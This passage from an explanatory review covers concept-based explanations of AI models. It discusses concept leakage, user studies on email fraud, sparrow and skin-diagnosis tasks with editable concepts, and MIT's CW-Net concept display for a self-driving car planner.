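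Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either, so it offers the same partial explanation with worse accuracy. This conflates explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model gave its answer. Without leakage, the concept scores can't fully explain the bird's species, but they do account for the model's answer, even when it is wrong. The leaky model is right more often, but its scores are no longer guaranteed to account for its answer.

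Researchers also disagree about information that passes between concepts. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that well-controlled leakage about the class can be useful but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable. Parisini and colleagues see a possible benefit, because a model that scores one concept badly can recover the information from another. The stochastic model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues gets a similar benefit by modeling the relationships between concepts explicitly.

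## Whether concept explanations help people decide

An explanation can be free of leakage and still be useless to the reader. Studies with people have measured four outcomes, illustrated here with the sparrow whose striped chest went undetected. A person understands the model if they know that it relies heavily on chest stripes. They can predict its output if they expect "Le Conte's sparrow" after seeing the gray box. They catch its error if they notice the stripes in the photograph and answer "Savannah sparrow" instead. They trust it if they are willing to act on its answers without checking them.

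An explanation can help people understand a model, predict its answers, trust it more or make better decisions with it, but success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at another. Someone who can predict every answer may still not know which answers are wrong, and more trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable. The experiment with captioned pictures tested understanding, while CRAFT's main user test and the test with lists of 8 to 32 concepts tested prediction. None measured whether people made better decisions with the model's help.

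### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues tested this with 705 people recruited online in the UK. In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 classified birds as Le Conte's sparrows or Savannah sparrows. Each person worked under one of four conditions: no support, the model's label only, the label with the six concept boxes, or the label with boxes that they could edit. Clicking an editable box switched its concept on or off and updated the label.

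The email model also used six concepts. A problem alert, time pressure and a request to open an attachment pointed to fraud. An update notification, an operational tone and a request for a reply pointed to a legitimate email.

Every participant classified ten items without feedback. The model got eight of the ten right. For the bird study, Bogani and colleagues chose 20 photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the concept labels by hand. For the email study, they removed the senders' addresses, since a suspicious address would have let people ignore the concepts. Removing the addresses made it easier to isolate the effect of the concepts, but it also made the task less like reading real email.

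The table gives the share of items that participants classified correctly.

| Support | Emails | Birds | Birds the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Concepts shown | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Concepts editable | 83% | 83% | 89% |

With emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy, with no statistically significant differences between them. With birds, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without support, while the label-only group did not. But the concept groups did not do significantly better than the label-only group, so these results don't show that concepts add anything to the label.

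The people who remained in the bird study's no-support group may also have been unusually careful, in which case the study would understate the benefit of support. Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those failures were in the no-support group.

The gains over the model were small, since accepting every label in the study would have been right 80% of the time. On the full set of test emails, the model is right 92.3% of the time. If people accepted its correct labels and rejected its wrong ones as often as they did in the study, those who saw the concepts would be right about 85% of the time, so they would do better to accept every label. This estimate is rough, because Bogani and colleagues deliberately included many difficult emails in the study.

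### Catching the model's errors

Both tasks had only two possible answers, so a participant who classified an item correctly when the model was wrong must have rejected the model's label. On the emails that the model misclassified, people who saw fixed concept boxes were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. Judging from the overall averages, both groups were right about 87% of the time on the emails that the model classified correctly. The concepts therefore seem to have helped people reject wrong labels without making them reject more of the correct ones.

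The bird study shows no such benefit from fixed boxes. For photographs that the model misclassified, the reported averages imply that people were right roughly 69% of the time without support, 55% with the label, 50% with the label and fixed boxes, and 60% when they could edit the boxes. None of these differences was significant, and there was no sign that seeing the concepts helped people notice a wrong species. The concept groups' lead over the label-only group came from photographs that the model had classified correctly.

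These comparisons depend on only four misclassified photographs and six misclassified emails in the pool, so one obvious mistake among them could change the result considerably.

### Who edited the concepts

Participants mostly edited the concepts as intended. In the bird study, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. In the email study, the figures were 22% and 9%. But they left most of the wrong concepts unchanged, and more than a third of the people who could edit never did.

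On birds, participants were right 88% of the time when they had changed at least one box and 79% when they had not. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. When Bogani and colleagues excluded the people who never edited a box, accuracy on birds with editable concepts rose to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). On the photographs the model got wrong, accuracy rose from 60% to 65%.

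This is their main evidence that an interactive model is better than a label alone, but it has a serious weakness: people who choose to edit may be more careful to begin with, and the label-only group still included people who would never have edited anything. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but consider it unlikely to explain the whole result, because excluding non-editors did not bring a comparable improvement on emails. Their detailed results weaken this reply, since on emails the exclusion raised the editing group's odds of a correct answer from about 15% to 41% above the label-only group's. The larger advantage was still not significant, but it is what one would expect if careful people were more likely to edit.

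### When concepts are likely to help

Bogani and colleagues conclude that people benefit when they find the task difficult, when the concepts are easy to identify, and when they actively use the model.

Perceived difficulty, rather than actual difficulty, matters here. Without support, participants were almost as accurate on birds as on emails, but they felt less sure about the birds. Across all conditions, they gave the highest confidence rating to 25% of their email answers and 12% of their bird answers. A person who already feels certain that an email is fraudulent has little reason to study six boxes.

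The sparrow features were also easier to agree on. Two of the researchers independently marked which concepts were present in the items, and they agreed on 90% of the marks for birds and 74% for emails. With that much disagreement about emails, a participant who changes a box may well be making it less accurate. The email model also detected only 7% of the requests to open an attachment and 24% of the requests for a reply in the test emails, so a gray box for either gave the reader almost no information about whether the email contained that request.

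The evidence for active use comes from comparing people who edited with the label-only group, and that comparison has the weakness already described. Two tasks are also too few to separate the three conditions. The bird task was less familiar, had clearer concepts, and used pictures instead of text, and any of these differences could explain why editing was associated with better answers there. A stronger test would keep the task the same and vary only one factor, for example by giving some participants vague concepts and others precise ones for the same photographs.

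### Confidence and trust

Editable concepts made people more confident in the bird study, where the median confidence rating was 4 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3 without support. Confidence did not differ between the groups in the email study.

A questionnaire with eight statements about trust showed no overall difference between the supported groups in either study. However, people who had edited at least one box agreed less than the label-only group that the system "can perform the task better than a novice human user" (median 4 versus 5 out of 7 for birds, and 3.5 versus 4 for emails). This was only one of the eight statements, and the lower rating may be reasonable, since these people had looked closely enough to find mistakes.

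Bogani and colleagues also looked for distrust in participants' behavior. For each photograph that the model had classified correctly, they counted how many of the displayed concepts were wrong, which was never more than two. Each wrong concept multiplied the odds that a participant accepted the correct species by about 0.72 with fixed boxes and about 1.2 with editable boxes. The two factors differed significantly from each other, but neither was clearly different from 1, which would mean no effect. A visible concept error may therefore lead people to reject a correct answer, and being able to fix the error may prevent this.

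### Studies with doctors

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 dermatology consultants, doctors and trainees each diagnosed ten photographs of skin conditions with a concept bottleneck model. The model was right about seven of the photographs. It displayed 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider for changing its score. Seven of the 12 participants used the sliders. They made 93 changes, 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis.

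The study shows how specialists use such a model, but not whether it improves their diagnoses, because every participant saw the label and could edit the concepts. Furby and colleagues compared groups in a second study, in which 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. The concepts included the dealer's first card and the total of the player's cards. Some groups saw only the suggested move, some also saw the concepts, and some could edit them. Half the groups used a model that was 98.9% accurate in testing, and the other half used one that was 81.3% accurate.

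People who saw concepts agreed with the model more often but did not make significantly better moves. Letting people edit the concepts affected accuracy about as much as only showing them. Furby and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of trust and report that this trust was sometimes misplaced. Agreement is a poor measure of trust by itself, since two players who both know the best move will agree even if neither trusts the other.

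Bogani and colleagues read the blackjack results a little more favorably, as some evidence that editing helps when the model is less accurate. They also point out that each group had only 13 people and that sliders are confusing for yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten.

Other recent work with clinicians is about explanations in general. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) studied specialists in kidney disease and obstetrics who used a system that shows the weight of each feature. Their confidence in a diagnosis rose when they could check the system's evidence, and their trust collapsed when a weight made no medical sense. When they disagreed with the system, they learned from it only if its reasoning was medically plausible.

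Checking whether an explanation makes medical sense is a sensible way for doctors to catch errors, but it favors explanations that sound right over explanations that are true to the model. A leaking concept score with an accepted medical name could pass this check, while an accurate report that the model relies on a ruler in the photograph would make a doctor distrust the model. The doctor would be right to distrust that model, but would have no reason to distrust the leaking one.

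Doctors' reported trust in AI can also differ from their behavior. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians said they were skeptical of an AI system's advice but relied on it anyway. In a later study by Gaube and colleagues, explanations helped less experienced clinicians the most and did not significantly help experts. The same review describes work by Buçinca and colleagues, whose participants often accepted wrong suggestions unless the interface made them stop and think. A concept-based interface could do this by asking users to judge each concept before showing them the model's judgment. This would also involve the third of users who never click on a box.

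### A self-driving car that displays concepts

The most realistic test of understanding and prediction used a car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) introduced the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which researchers at MIT and the company Motional developed. CW-Net is part of a planner, which chooses the path a car will follow, so the results don't show whether concepts help people judge a classification.

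The original planner proposes several paths, computes an activation z for each path in the current scene, and turns that activation into a score for how closely the path resembles human driving. The car follows the path with the highest score. CW-Net replaces the final scoring layer with two new ones:

score = R′(C(z))

Here C computes concept scores for situations such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle", and R′ computes the path's score from those concept scores alone. Kenny and colleagues left the rest of the network unchanged and trained these two layers together to predict the labeled situations and choose the same paths as the original planner. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data contained 130 million labeled driving scenes. In simulation, driving performance changed by less than 1%.

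A screen in the car displayed the concept scores as percentages while an experienced safety driver supervised. In one test, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. But the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose just before each stop, even with no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

In another test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, so the driver had reason to think the planner was taking the cyclist into account. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. After noticing this, the driver began to switch on self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the car's sensors had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked the inputs it needed to respond and had chosen paths that would have caused a collision. A separate rule-based safety system had stopped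 the car.

The cyclist case shows how an explanation can correct a belief that the car's behavior alone would have reinforced. But the low score wasn't conclusive, because the concept detector could have missed the cyclist. In the 2024 experiments, the detector found 77% of the situations it was supposed to find, but only 23% of its positive reports were correct on average.

Such weak detection raises the possibility of leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Training also adjusted the scores to reproduce the original planner's choices, and they did so almost perfectly despite matching their labels badly. Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the scores determine the choice of path, but that would be true even if the scores carried extra information. Removing the cone proved that the driver's first explanation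 was wrong, but not that the planner had mistaken something for a stopped vehicle. MIT News describes concept detection with the large training set as accurate, so the later version may leak less.

To test the effect on more people, Kenny and colleagues recreated the cone, the cyclist and a third situation online for 120 participants. A control group received a generic explanation instead of the concepts. Participants rated their agreement with the driver's original, mistaken belief. Agreement averaged 3.37 with the concept explanation and 5.46 in the control group, a large difference. These ratings measure understanding, and only for three situations in which the researchers already knew that the explanation counted against the mistaken belief.

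According to MIT News, larger online studies asked people to predict what the car would do next in real driving situations from Las Vegas, and the explanations significantly improved their predictions. The article doesn't give the size of the improvement. The evidence on whether explanations help the driver in the car comes from a few situations on the test track. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's own account, adds that the team used an earlier experimental planner with notable gaps, so the explanations could reveal more errors than they would with a better planner.

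Even a correct prediction has to come early enough for the driver to act on it. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the project's page calls CW-Net a proof of concept and notes that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages. A driver approaching a cyclist may not have the time to do this that an engineer reviewing a test has.
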